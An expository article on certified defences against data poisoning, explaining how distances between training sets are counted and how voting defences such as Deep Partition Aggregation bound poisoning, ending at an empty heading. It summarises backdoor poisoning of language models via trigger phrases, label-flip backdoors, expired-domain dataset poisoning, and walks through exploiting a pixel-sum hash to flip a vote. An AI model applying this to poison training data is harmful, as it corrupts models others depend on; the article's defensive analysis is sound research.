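# How certified defences against data poisoning measure the change to a training set

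## What a poisoning certificate promises

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. In classification, the simplest setting, the training set is a collection of labelled points, each of which pairs a description of an object (its features) with the object's class (its label). In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each labelled point is a small greyscale image paired with a digit from 0 to 9, and the training set has 60,000 such points. A learning algorithm turns the training set into a classifier, which assigns labels to new inputs, known as test inputs. An attacker who alters the training set can therefore influence predictions without touching the finished classifier or the test inputs.

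Attackers can often add data to a training set easily. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, observe that when a system learns from its users, an attacker can insert false data by opening an account. Some attackers try to lower the model's overall accuracy, while others want to change a single prediction. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the training data so that the model approves the loan. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or patch of pixels, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose.

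### Four kinds of change

Insertion adds a point to the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents scattered through the text. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size trained on 250 of these documents wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. This is relevant to certificates because most of them also bound a number of points.

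An attacker can poison a training set just by deleting points from it. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) made a classifier mislabel one chosen test input only by leaving out training points. Their simplest method removes the points nearest to that input that do not have the label the attacker wants. When the attacker knew the learning method, the attack typically succeeded 80 to 100% of the time. A filter that looks for suspicious points does not help against this attack, because every remaining point is genuine.

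Modification replaces an existing point with another, so the size of the set stays the same. Some large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attacker who buys expired domains on such a list and puts different images at the old addresses. The captions stay the same, so the attacker changes the features but not the labels. Buying a domain is therefore enough to modify such a dataset, although Steinhardt and colleagues had set modification aside in 2017 on the ground that an attacker would first have to compromise the system that stores the data.

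A label flip changes only the label of a training example. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, used label flips to plant a backdoor. They first trained models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data, then searched for labels on the clean images that would make a new model follow the same course of training. Corrupting 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels (2%) in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, gave the backdoor a success rate of 99.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8%. An attacker may well be able to change only labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) gives the example of crowd-sourced annotation, where outsiders label images that they cannot edit.

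### The general form of a certificate

A defender can try out a defence against all of these attacks and still learn little about the next one. Certified defences replace the trial with a proof. Let D be the training set in hand, x a test input, and h(D, x) the label that the classifier gives to x after training on D. A certificate is a proof that

h(D′, x) = h(D, x) for every D′ in B(D, r),

where B(D, r) is the set of all training sets within distance r of D. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write their guarantee in this form. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, carry it over to language models, with a generated token in place of the label. The proof has to hold for every D′ in the set, including those that no known attack would produce.

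B therefore determines what the guarantee covers, and r has no meaning until the distance is defined. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) ties every certificate to a "poisoning model", a rule that fixes which altered training sets the attacker can reach with a given effort. It lists six such models: insertion alone, deletion alone, modification alone, modification with insertion, modification with deletion, and all three together.

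A defender could describe a certificate for any one of these sets as "robust to one poisoned point", but the sets differ greatly in size. On MNIST, B(D, 1) contains 60,000 training sets besides D itself if the attacker may only delete a point, and 540,000 if the attacker may only flip a label, because each image can take nine other digits. If the attacker may insert a point, there are as many altered sets as possible labelled images, a number with about 1,900 digits, because each image has 784 pixels of 256 grey levels. Modifying a point allows roughly 60,000 times more.

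One certificate implies another if it covers every change the other covers; covering a larger number of changes is not enough. Every label flip is a modification, so a certificate for one arbitrary modification also covers one label flip, but a certificate for label flips does not cover a change to a single pixel. Insertion and deletion produce different training sets, so a certificate for one does not cover the other. Researchers still treat different kinds of change separately. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which deals with models that classify the nodes of a network, has one certificate for flipped labels and another for changes to the network's links.

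The definition does not require D to be clean, and Ghitu and Wicker stress that defences built on voting make no such assumption. Suppose D is already poisoned. If the distance is the same in both directions and the original set lies within r of D, then the original is one of the sets in B(D, r), and training on it would have given the same prediction. This reasoning can fail when the threat model allows changes in only one direction. If an attacker has inserted points into D, recovering the original means deleting them, so a certificate computed on D for further insertions does not cover the original.

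### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of a test input is the largest r for which the certificate holds, and it varies between inputs. Papers use different names for it (Jia and colleagues write "certified poisoning size") and occasionally a different convention. Ghitu and Wicker define their stability radius as the smallest r at which some allowed training set changes the output, which is one more than the largest safe value. Their example of a guarantee against anyone who changes "less than 250 inputs" therefore corresponds to a certified radius of 249, in whatever unit the distance uses.

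Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the size of any change to the training set that could alter the prediction. An attacker who exceeds it may still fail. Defenders settle for a lower bound because the exact minimum can be very hard to compute. For attacks that alter only labels, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that the problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which are among the simplest. This means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

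Certified accuracy summarises the radii of a whole test set as a curve. At a given r, it is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. For example, if five test inputs have radii 0, 2, 5, 8 and 12, and the classifier mislabels only the one with radius 8, certified accuracy at r = 5 is two in five. The inputs with radii 5 and 12 count, but the one with radius 8 does not, because its prediction is stable but wrong. Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at r = 100, or 9,110 of the 10,000 test images. Whichever 100 changes the attacker makes, accuracy on those images stays at least 91.1%, with a small allowance for error because the radii are estimated by sampling.

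Accuracy under any real attack may well be higher than certified accuracy. Levine and Feizi point out that certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget on each test input, with a different poisoned training set each time. In practice the attacker has to choose one training set for all the inputs, and that set may not make all the vulnerable predictions wrong at once. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compute a bound on the number of predictions that one poisoned set can change.

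### Unchanged, correct, and correct on average

A certificate guarantees that a prediction would stay the same if the training data were changed within a given radius, whether or not the prediction is right. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". He argues that this is the more useful guarantee when a classifier decides on a loan or parole, because it rules out that somebody forced the outcome by changing the training data within that radius. Only certified accuracy also measures correctness, and it can do so because the people who run the test know the true labels. Nobody knows the true label for a new applicant, so the certificate can guarantee only that the prediction would not change.

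Steinhardt and colleagues use "certified" in an older sense, to mean a bound on the average loss on test data. The attacker may add points up to a stated fraction of the clean data, and the defender discards outliers and trains on the rest. For telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, they obtain an upper bound of 7% error with 30% poisoned data, assuming the defender knows the true centre of each class. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, their attack drove the error to 40%. The bounds are also approximate because they rely on training and test data being alike, and on the outlier filter leaving the clean points mostly undisturbed.

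Levine and Feizi distinguish distributional guarantees from pointwise ones. A distributional guarantee limits how many predictions go wrong, but the attacker can still choose which ones. Even an exact bound of 7% would therefore not have stopped the loan applicant, who needs only one wrong prediction. A pointwise guarantee, which covers a single prediction, would stop him if it covered his application and his changes stayed within the radius, but it would not protect anyone else's application. Levine and Feizi's own guarantee is pointwise, as are those of Rosenfeld and of Jia and colleagues.

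### Majority voting

Many pointwise certificates come from a vote. The defender trains a number of base classifiers, each on part of the training set, and outputs the label that most of them choose. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, explain that this helps because a point used to train only a few base classifiers can sway only a few votes. Suppose a defender splits nine labelled points into three groups of three and trains one base classifier on each group. All three label a test image as a 7. An attacker then inserts a single point, which lands in one of the groups. The defender assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can dictate the vote of that group's classifier. The count goes from 3–0 to 2–1, and the prediction is still 7. If the count had started at 2–1, the same insertion could have changed it to 1–2.

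Each captured vote takes one from the leading label and can give one to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by at most two. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore survives the capture of any k votes. In the example, the lead is three, so it survives the capture of one vote. The argument holds for any type of base classifier, from a linear model to a deep network, because it assumes the attacker fully controls the vote of every poisoned classifier.

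It counts captured votes, however, and a certificate has to count changed points. To convert votes to points, the defender must know how many base classifiers a single change can affect. The inserted point above affected one. In bagging, where the base classifiers learn from random subsamples that may overlap, a point can affect several. Modifying a point can also move it from one group to another, which affects the classifiers trained on both.

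The changes covered by a certificate for "100 poisoned points" depend on how the paper counts them. In Jia and colleagues' result, the 100 points may be any mixture of insertions, deletions and modifications, each counting as one. In Levine and Feizi's general certificate, a modified point counts as two. Rosenfeld counts only label flips.

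## Two ways of counting changed points

As before, D is the given training set and D′ is an altered version of it. Assume for now that no point occurs twice in either set. Let a be the number of points removed (those in D but not in D′) and b the number added (those in D′ but not in D). Modifying a point raises both a and b by one, because it removes the old version and adds a new one. A certificate for "100 poisoned points" has to combine a and b into one number, and there are two common ways to do this.

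### Symmetric difference and edit count

Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the symmetric difference, a + b. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes the same quantity as the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one training set into the other. Modifying one point therefore counts as two changes.

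Jia and colleagues take the larger of the two numbers, although their formula for the edit count looks different:

max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|.

Here |D| is the number of points in D, and D ∩ D′ is the set of points that D and D′ share. If they share c points, then D has c + a points and D′ has c + b, so the larger set has c + max(a, b). Subtracting c leaves max(a, b).

This is also the smallest number of insertions, deletions and modifications that turns D into D′. Each operation can remove at most one unwanted point and add at most one missing point, so the attacker needs at least max(a, b) operations. That many are enough, because the attacker can pair removed points with added points, modify one into the other, and then insert or delete whatever is left over. For example, if D′ lacks 30 of the points in D and has 50 new ones, the attacker can make 30 modifications and 20 insertions. The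 edit count is then 50, and the symmetric difference is 30 + 50 = 80.

The pairs do not have to match what the attacker did. Someone who deletes 100 photographs of dogs and inserts 100 photographs of lorries has carried out 200 operations, but the edit count is 100, the same as for retouching 100 photographs.

### Converting one radius into the other

The larger of two non-negative numbers is never more than their sum, and the sum is never more than twice the larger:

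max(a, b) ≤ a + b ≤ 2 · max(a, b).

The two distances are equal when the attacker only inserts or only deletes points. The symmetric difference is twice the other distance when the attacker inserts as many points as he deletes.

Suppose a prediction has a certified radius of r in symmetric difference. An attacker who makes k edits produces a symmetric difference of at most 2k, so the certificate guarantees the prediction against up to r/2 edits, rounded down. It cannot guarantee more, because modifying one further point would take the symmetric difference above r.

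Now suppose the radius is r in edit count. If a + b is at most r, then max(a, b) is too, so the certificate covers every change of up to r units of symmetric difference. It does not cover every change of r + 1 units, because r + 1 additions exceed the radius. If the numbers of removals and additions are equal, however, it covers changes of up to 2r units.

Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 base classifiers on MNIST and certified correct classifications for at least half of the test images at a symmetric difference of 509. This covers 254 arbitrary modifications, since each modification counts as one deletion and one insertion. On CIFAR-10, with 50 base classifiers, the corresponding figure was 9, which covers four modifications and one further insertion or deletion.

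Converting a radius to the other unit and back loses information. An edit radius of 100 guarantees a symmetric-difference radius of 100, but converting that second figure back guarantees only 50 edits. It is therefore safer to quote a radius in its original unit and convert it only for the attack under discussion.

### A triangle and a square

The two distances can be compared on a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, where each altered training set corresponds to a point with whole-number coordinates. A radius of r in symmetric difference allows the triangle with corners (0, 0), (r, 0) and (0, r). A radius of r in edit count allows the square with the same three corners and a fourth at (r, r). The square contains the triangle and fits inside a triangle with sides twice as long. These two facts are the geometric form of the pair of inequalities above.

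At r = 100, the triangle contains 5,151 whole-number points and the square contains 10,201. The difference in the number of possible training sets is far larger. At the square's far corner, the attacker adds 100 training points and removes 100, and can pair any set of additions with any set of removals. In a training set of 60,000 points, there are about 10^320 ways to choose the 100 to remove.

Descriptions of the two regions can sound almost identical. Wang and colleagues let the attacker insert or remove points up to a bound on the total, which gives the triangle. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) define an "adding-or-removing" attacker who may remove points up to the budget and then add points up to the same budget, which gives the square. A budget of 100 thus permits 100 operations under the first definition and 200 under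 the second.

Chen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by setting separate limits for insertions, deletions and modifications. If the limits are i, d and m, the attacker can remove at most d + m points and add at most i + m. Additions can exceed removals by at most i and fall short of them by at most d. On the graph, the allowed combinations form a strip along the diagonal. The largest symmetric difference within it is i + d + 2m.

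The choice of distance also affects comparisons between defences. Wang and colleagues compare Levine and Feizi's partition aggregation on CIFAR-10 with defences that use random subsamples. Partition aggregation certifies more than 46% of test images at 10 poisoned points and about 34% at 20, against less than 40% and less than 25% for the random methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the papers on random subsampling use a "somewhat more general threat model", but argue that all the methods can handle insertions, which they consider the most practical threat. The comparison is reasonable for insertions. But modifying 10 points gives a symmetric difference of 20, so partition aggregation certifies only about 34% of images in that case, and the random methods' figure of less than 40% may well be higher.

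### Distances that apply only to some pairs

Symmetric difference and edit count are defined for any two training sets. Other distances are defined only for certain pairs. An undefined distance is usually treated as infinite, so no certificate in that unit covers the change, however large its radius.

The replacement distance requires D and D′ to be the same size, and counts the points that differ. Gao and colleagues also let the attacker reorder the data, so the distance is a, which equals b. An edit radius of r therefore covers r replacements, and a symmetric-difference radius of r covers floor(r/2). A replacement radius can't in general be converted into either of these, because a single insertion changes the size of the set. Gao and colleagues call replacement attacks "essentially as powerful" as their adding-or-removing attacks, and extend two of their theorems from one to the other.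 But those theorems concern what an algorithm can learn under attack, so they can't be used to convert an existing certificate for 100 replacements into one for an insertion.

Some papers also fix the order of the data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) compares the two training sets position by position and does not allow insertions or deletions. It bounds the number of changed positions and, separately, how much each point may change. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), each poisoned point takes the same place in the training sequence as the point it replaced. Order can matter because neural networks usually train on small batches in sequence, so the same points in a different order may produce a different model. Levine and Feizi avoid this dependence on order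 by sorting the points before training.

Counting by position can give very different results from counting by content. OpenDP, a software library for differential privacy (a way of limiting how much one person's data can affect a result), includes one distance that counts the positions at which two lists of equal length differ and another that counts insertions and deletions at particular positions. Moving the first of 60,000 distinct points to the end of a list changes the point at every position, so the first distance is 60,000. The second is 2, because the move takes one deletion and one insertion. The symmetric difference is 0, because the list still contains the same points.

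*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* uses the label-flip distance, which requires D and D′ to have the same features and is the number of labels that differ between them. A certificate for r replacements also covers r flips.

The insertion-only distance is b, and it applies only when D′ contains every point of D. The deletion-only distance is a, and it applies only when D contains every point of D′. These two cases are the axes of the graph. Neither distance is symmetric, since swapping D and D′ turns one into the other.

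*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) considers both insertions and deletions. It covers errors in a dataset as well as deliberate attacks, with separate models for missing data, wrong labels and fake data. If a survey has missed low-income neighbourhoods, the defender must consider insertions to know whether the prediction would be the same with the missing people included. If the dataset contains fake entries, the defender must consider deletions to know whether the prediction would be the same without them. Each model can also apply to one group only, such as women in a university's admissions records, which restricts the set of possible changes but not the number of points that can change.

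### Four attacks on 60,000 points

In this example, four attackers each start with the same training set of 60,000 distinct points. The first inserts 100 new points, the second deletes 100, the third alters the features of 100 but not their labels, and the fourth flips the labels of 100. Every new or altered point differs from all the others.

| Distance from the original | 100 inserted | 100 deleted | 100 with altered features | 100 with flipped labels |
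|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed (a) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Points added (b) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Symmetric difference (a + b) | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Edit count (max(a, b)) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replacement | undefined | undefined | 100 | 100 |
| Label flips | undefined | undefined | undefined | 100 |
| Insertion only | 100 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Deletion only | undefined | 100 | undefined | undefined |

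A certificate with radius 100 covers all four attacks if the unit is the edit count, but only the insertions and deletions if the unit is the symmetric difference. Raising the radius to 200 would cover all four under the symmetric difference. If the unit is the label flip, the certificate covers only the last attack, and a larger radius would not add the other three because they change which images are in the training set.

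Altered features and flipped labels differ in only one row. Neither the symmetric difference nor the edit count depends on which part of a point the attacker changed, or by how much, so making one pixel of an image slightly brighter counts the same as replacing the whole image.

### Repeated points

Both the symmetric difference and the edit count depend on how duplicates are treated. Levine and Feizi define a training set as a mathematical set, in which a point is either present or absent. Wang and colleagues define it as a multiset, in which the same point can occur several times. If an attacker inserts 100 identical copies of one new point, both distances between D and D′ are 1 for sets and 100 for multisets. Similarly, if D contains five copies of a point and the attacker deletes one, both distances are 0 for sets and 1 for multisets.

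All the formulas above work for multisets as long as every term counts copies. For each point, D and D′ then share the smaller of their two numbers of copies, so if D has five copies and D′ has three, they share three. If |D| counted copies but D ∩ D′ did not, and one point appeared twice in D, the edit count between D and itself would be 1 instead of 0.

Label flips can cause problems too. Suppose D contains the same image twice, once labelled "cat" and once labelled "dog", and an attacker changes "dog" to "cat". The two points are now identical, so a set keeps only one of them. The symmetric difference is 1 rather than 2, and the training set shrinks although nobody deleted a point. In an appendix, Levine and Feizi solve this by treating each image as a single point with a set of labels and counting any change to that set as one flip. They did not need this in their experiments because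 their datasets had no repeated images.

In partition aggregation, 100 copies of one point can do no more damage than a single copy can in the worst case. Levine and Feizi assign each point to a part of the training set with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the point into a number. For images, the function adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of parts, and takes the remainder. An image whose pixels sum to 26,000 leaves a remainder of 800 on division by 1,200, so it goes to part 800. Every exact copy has the same sum and goes to the same part, whatever else is in the training set, so the attacker cannot spread the copies out by adding more. The copies affect only one base classifier, which casts one vote. A prediction with a certified radius of 1 therefore stays the same when all 100 copies are added, even though the multiset distance is 100.

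This helps the defender little, because an attacker can easily avoid making exact copies. If the attacker brightens one dark pixel by one grey level in the second image, by two in the third and so on, the pixel sums run from 26,000 to 26,099 and the hash function assigns the images to 100 different parts. The images still look the same to a person, but they are now 100 different points, so the poisoned training set is at distance 100 from the original set under either convention.

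In bagging, inserting more exact copies of a point affects more base classifiers. Suppose each base classifier trains on 100 points drawn at random with replacement. If an attacker inserts one new point into a training set of 60,000, about 0.17% of the base classifiers will train on it. If he inserts 100 copies, about 15% will train on at least one. The defender therefore has to count copies separately or remove duplicates before drawing the samples.

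### Percentages

Papers often express the size of an attack as a percentage of the training set, which can mean either the clean set or the poisoned one. If an attacker inserts 600 points into a set of 60,000, the inserted points are 1.00% of the clean set but 0.99% of the poisoned one, which has 60,600 points. If the attacker deletes 600 points instead, they are 1.00% of the clean set and 1.01% of the remaining 59,400. Modifications and label flips don't change the size of the set, so 600 of them are 1.00% either way. Levine and Feizi describe 600 label flips on MNIST as 1.0% of the training set's labels.

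The gap between the two percentages grows with the size of the attack. If inserted points equal a fraction f of the clean set, they make up f/(1 + f) of the poisoned set. Steinhardt and colleagues measure the attacker's budget as a fraction of the clean data, so the 30% in their experiment is about 23% of the data the defender receives. An attacker who doubles the size of the training set has added points equal to 100% of the clean set, which make up 50% of the poisoned set.

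The measured size of a change also depends on the unit of distance. If an attacker modifies 600 points in a 60,000-point training set, the edit count is 600, or 1% of the set, but the symmetric difference is 1,200, or 2%. Replacing every point would give 100% by edit count and 200% by symmetric difference.

A defender who suspects that his data is already poisoned knows only the size of the set in hand. Suppose it has 60,000 points and he believes that an attacker inserted 1%. The clean set is 600 deletions away if that means 1% of the set in hand, but at most 594 away if it means 1% of the clean set. A deletion radius of 595 would therefore be large enough only if the 1% refers to the clean set.

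## Partition aggregation and why one modified point costs two

Levine and Feizi call their version of partition aggregation Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA. The defender hashes each labelled point into one of k parts, trains one base classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A tie goes to the class with the lowest number.

The hash function must depend only on the point itself, so that inserting one point leaves the others in their parts. If the defender instead assigned points to parts in rotation, the first to part 0, the second to part 1 and so on, an attacker who inserted one point at the top of the list would move every later point to the next part, and all k parts would change.

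Training must also produce the same classifier whenever it runs on the same part. Neural networks usually start from random settings, so two classifiers trained on identical data can vote differently even without an attack. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They give each part a different seed, which makes the base classifiers' outputs less alike.

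### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the class that wins for a test input x, and let n_c be its number of votes. For any rival class c′, let t_c′ be 1 if c′ has a smaller class number than c, and 0 otherwise. A rival with t_c′ = 1 would win a tie, so it needs one vote fewer to overtake c. Levine and Feizi's Theorem 1 gives the certified radius as

r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all rivals and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For every training set D′ whose symmetric difference from D is at most r, the ensemble still assigns x to class c.

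The proof starts by comparing the parts under D and D′. A part differs only if a point that belongs to just one of the two sets hashes to it. Each such point hashes to exactly one part, so the number of parts that differ is at most the number of such points, which is the size of the symmetric difference. A base classifier trained on an unchanged part casts the same vote, so at most r votes change.

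After r changed votes, class c has at least n_c − r votes, and a rival has at most n_c′ + r. Class c still wins if

n_c − r ≥ n_c′ + r + t_c′

for every rival. Rearranged, this says that 2r is at most n_c − (n_c′ + t_c′), and the theorem takes the largest whole number r that satisfies it.

The tie-breaking term can change the radius by one. If the vote is 34 to 14, ten changed votes can tie it at 24 each. The radius is 10 if the winner has the smaller class number and 9 otherwise. The calculation is deterministic, so the certificate has no error rate.

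The proof bounds the number of parts that change. It uses the symmetric difference only because that is never smaller than the number of changed parts. The symmetric difference can be much larger, since an attacker who rewrites every point in one part changes only that part and therefore at most one vote.

### Why a fifth modification can succeed

Suppose a defender uses 50 parts, and the base classifiers give a test image 34 votes for "dog", 15 for "cat" and 1 for "horse". The lead is 19 votes, or 18 if "cat" would win a tie. Half of either number, rounded down, is 9, so the certified radius is 9.

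If the attacker inserts one image into each of nine parts that voted "dog", and all nine classifiers switch to "cat", the count becomes 25 to 24 and "dog" still wins. A tenth insertion could make it 24 to 25. The same figures apply to deletions.

A modification can change two votes, because the old version of the point leaves one part and the new version may join another. Four modifications can affect eight parts, which at worst makes the vote 26 to 23. The remaining unit of the radius covers one more insertion or deletion, but not a fifth modification.

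The fifth could succeed if, for example, the parts are numbered from 0 to 49 and parts 0 to 9 all voted "dog". Under Levine and Feizi's pixel-sum hash, the attacker can take one image from each of parts 0 to 4 and add five to one of its pixel values. This moves the five images to parts 5 to 9, which changes ten parts in total. If all ten classifiers switch to "cat", "dog" has 24 votes and "cat" has 25, so the prediction changes.

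The attacker can replace each of the five images with any other image and give it any label, as long as the new pixel sum assigns it to the part he wants. Slightly brightening the five images would be unlikely to change the predictions of ten classifiers.

Some modifications affect only one part. If the attacker brightens one pixel by a single level and darkens another by the same amount, the sum of the pixel values doesn't change, so the image stays in the same part. If the new version were assigned to a part at random, it would land in its old one about once in 50 times. But the attacker can compute the hash and avoid this whenever a second vote is useful to him.

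### The cost depends on the hash

The hash uses the sum of an image's pixels and not its label, so an image with a flipped label stays in its part and affects only one base classifier. Levine and Feizi point this out in an appendix on SS-DPA, their variant of DPA for label flips, but the reasoning also applies to DPA with the same hash. In the example above, the radius of 9 covers nine label flips, although nine flips make a symmetric difference of 18. If the hash combined the image with its label, a flip could move the point to another part, and the radius would cover only four flips.

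*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* turns this dependence into a general theorem. A prediction stays the same as long as

d_h × (distance between D and D′) ≤ r,

where r comes from the votes as before and d_h is the largest number of parts that one unit of distance can change. For DPA with an arbitrary hash, d_h is 1 if the unit is the symmetric difference and 2 if it is the edit count.

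For its own certificates, the paper hashes each link by the features of the two nodes it connects, and each label by the features of its node, none of which the attacker can change. Inserting or deleting a link affects one part, redirecting a link affects two, and flipping a label affects one. When an attack changes both links and labels, the paper adds the number of flipped labels to the size of the symmetric difference between the original and modified sets of links. A radius of 9 would cover five flipped labels and two redirected links.

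Suppose every record in the training set has an identifier that the attacker cannot alter, and the defender assigns records to parts by hashing only the identifier. A modified record then stays in its part whatever the attacker does to its features or label, so the modification counts as one change. An insertion or deletion also counts as one, because it affects only one part. These counts are a deduction from Levine and Feizi's proof, not a result that they report.

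The table gives the largest number of base classifiers that a single change can affect under three kinds of hash.

| Change | Hash of image and label | Hash of image only | Hash of trusted identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label flip | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered features, same label | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Altered features and label | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If records were assigned to parts by identifier, the radius of 9 would cover nine arbitrary modifications instead of four. The certificate would then count the identifiers whose records differ, which can be more than the edit count. If an attacker deletes nine records and inserts nine others under new identifiers, the edit count is 9, but 18 parts can change. Swapping the contents of two records can change two parts, even though the collection of images stays the same and the edit count is 0.

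Image collections published as lists of web addresses come close to this situation, because someone who buys an expired domain can replace the images but not the listed addresses. A defender who hashed the address would lose one vote for each replaced image. Hashing the domain name instead would put all the images from a domain into the same part, so the defender would lose only one vote for each purchased domain, however many images it held. The parts might then differ greatly in size.

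*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) gives a certificate that counts a modification as one change. In programming by example, software writes a program from rows of sample inputs and outputs. The defence splits the rows into groups, writes one program for each group and takes a vote on how the programs behave. Each row belongs to one group, so an attacker who corrupts k rows can change at most k votes.

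### DPA's results in modifications

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They report the median radius, the largest symmetric difference at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. The last column of the table gives half this radius, rounded down.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a base classifier | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median radius (symmetric difference) | Arbitrary modifications |
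|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 224 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 254 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 10 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 2 |

Because the hash does not use labels, the radii in the table cover the same number of label flips, without any halving.

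More parts allow larger radii, since no radius can exceed half the number of votes. With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote has a radius of only 24 or 25, depending on how ties are broken. Each modification counts as two changes, so either radius covers at most 12 modifications.

More parts also leave each base classifier with less data. With 3,000 parts on MNIST, each classifier trains on about 20 images and is right only half the time, yet the vote is right for 93% of test images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, going from 50 parts to 250 leaves about 200 images in each part, and the median radius falls from 9 to 5. With 1,000 parts, the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the test images even without an attack, so there is no median to report.

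The shortage can be worse in networks, where few nodes have labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* split the labels of Cora-ML, a standard test network with seven classes, into 281 parts, which left an average of four labelled nodes per part. Even with 80 parts, accuracy was close to 40%, against about 79% for a single model trained on everything. To compensate, the paper adds labels that a model has guessed. The guesses for each part use only that part's own labels, so a flipped label still affects only one vote.

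### Finite Aggregation

DPA's certificate assumes that every classifier the attacker controls switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. A classifier that voted for a third class could shrink the lead by only one, and one that already voted for the runner-up could not shrink it at all. This makes no difference in DPA, because each point affects only one classifier and the attacker can choose parts whose classifiers voted for the winner.

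In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues spread each point over several classifiers to give the attacker less choice. The defender splits the training set into k × d small groups and trains k × d base classifiers, each on d of the groups, with every group going to d classifiers. As in DPA with k parts, each classifier sees about 1/k of the data, and each inserted or deleted point affects 1/k of the votes.

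The d classifiers that share a group may vote differently. Suppose d is 4 and, for a test image, two classifiers vote for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for a third class. Poisoning this group can shrink the lead by at most 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes, compared with 8 in the worst case for four classifiers. The certificate calculates this maximum for every group. For a symmetric difference of s, it adds the s largest maximums and checks whether the total is enough to overturn the lead.

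A modified point leaves one group and may enter another, so the certificate has to account for its effect on both. Finite Aggregation therefore counts a modified point as two changes, as DPA does. It also keeps DPA's pixel-sum hash, so a point with a flipped label stays in its group and affects only the d classifiers that use that group. Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, but the defender has to train d times as many classifiers.

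### Hash bagging

Chen and colleagues designed hash bagging to let the defender choose both the number of base classifiers and the amount of data for each. One hash function splits the training set into parts of the chosen size. If the defender wants more classifiers than there are parts, a second hash function splits the whole training set again, and so on. Among the parts that one hash function creates, an attack can change at most

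insertions + deletions + 2 × modifications.

If one hash function is enough, hash bagging splits the data in the same way as DPA. A defender who has 60,000 points and wants 100 classifiers with about 1,200 points each needs two hash functions, because one gives only 50 parts of that size. Each inserted point then affects two of the 100 votes, and each modified point can affect four. These shares, 2% and 4%, are the same as with 50 classifiers and one hash function.

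Chen and colleagues use this budget to compute their collective certificate for a whole test set. On CIFAR-10 with 50 classifiers and a budget of 10, certifying each prediction separately guaranteed 4,705 correct predictions out of 10,000. The collective certificate raised this to 5,113. Both figures hold for ten insertions or deletions, but only five modifications.

Ghitu and Wicker have a similar collective certificate for language models, in which base models trained on disjoint parts of the data vote on each token. The attacker has one budget, K, for all the test inputs. The certificate covers modifications only if each unit of K stands for at most one changed part. A modification that moves a document from one part to another changes both, so it uses two units.

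### Run-Off Election

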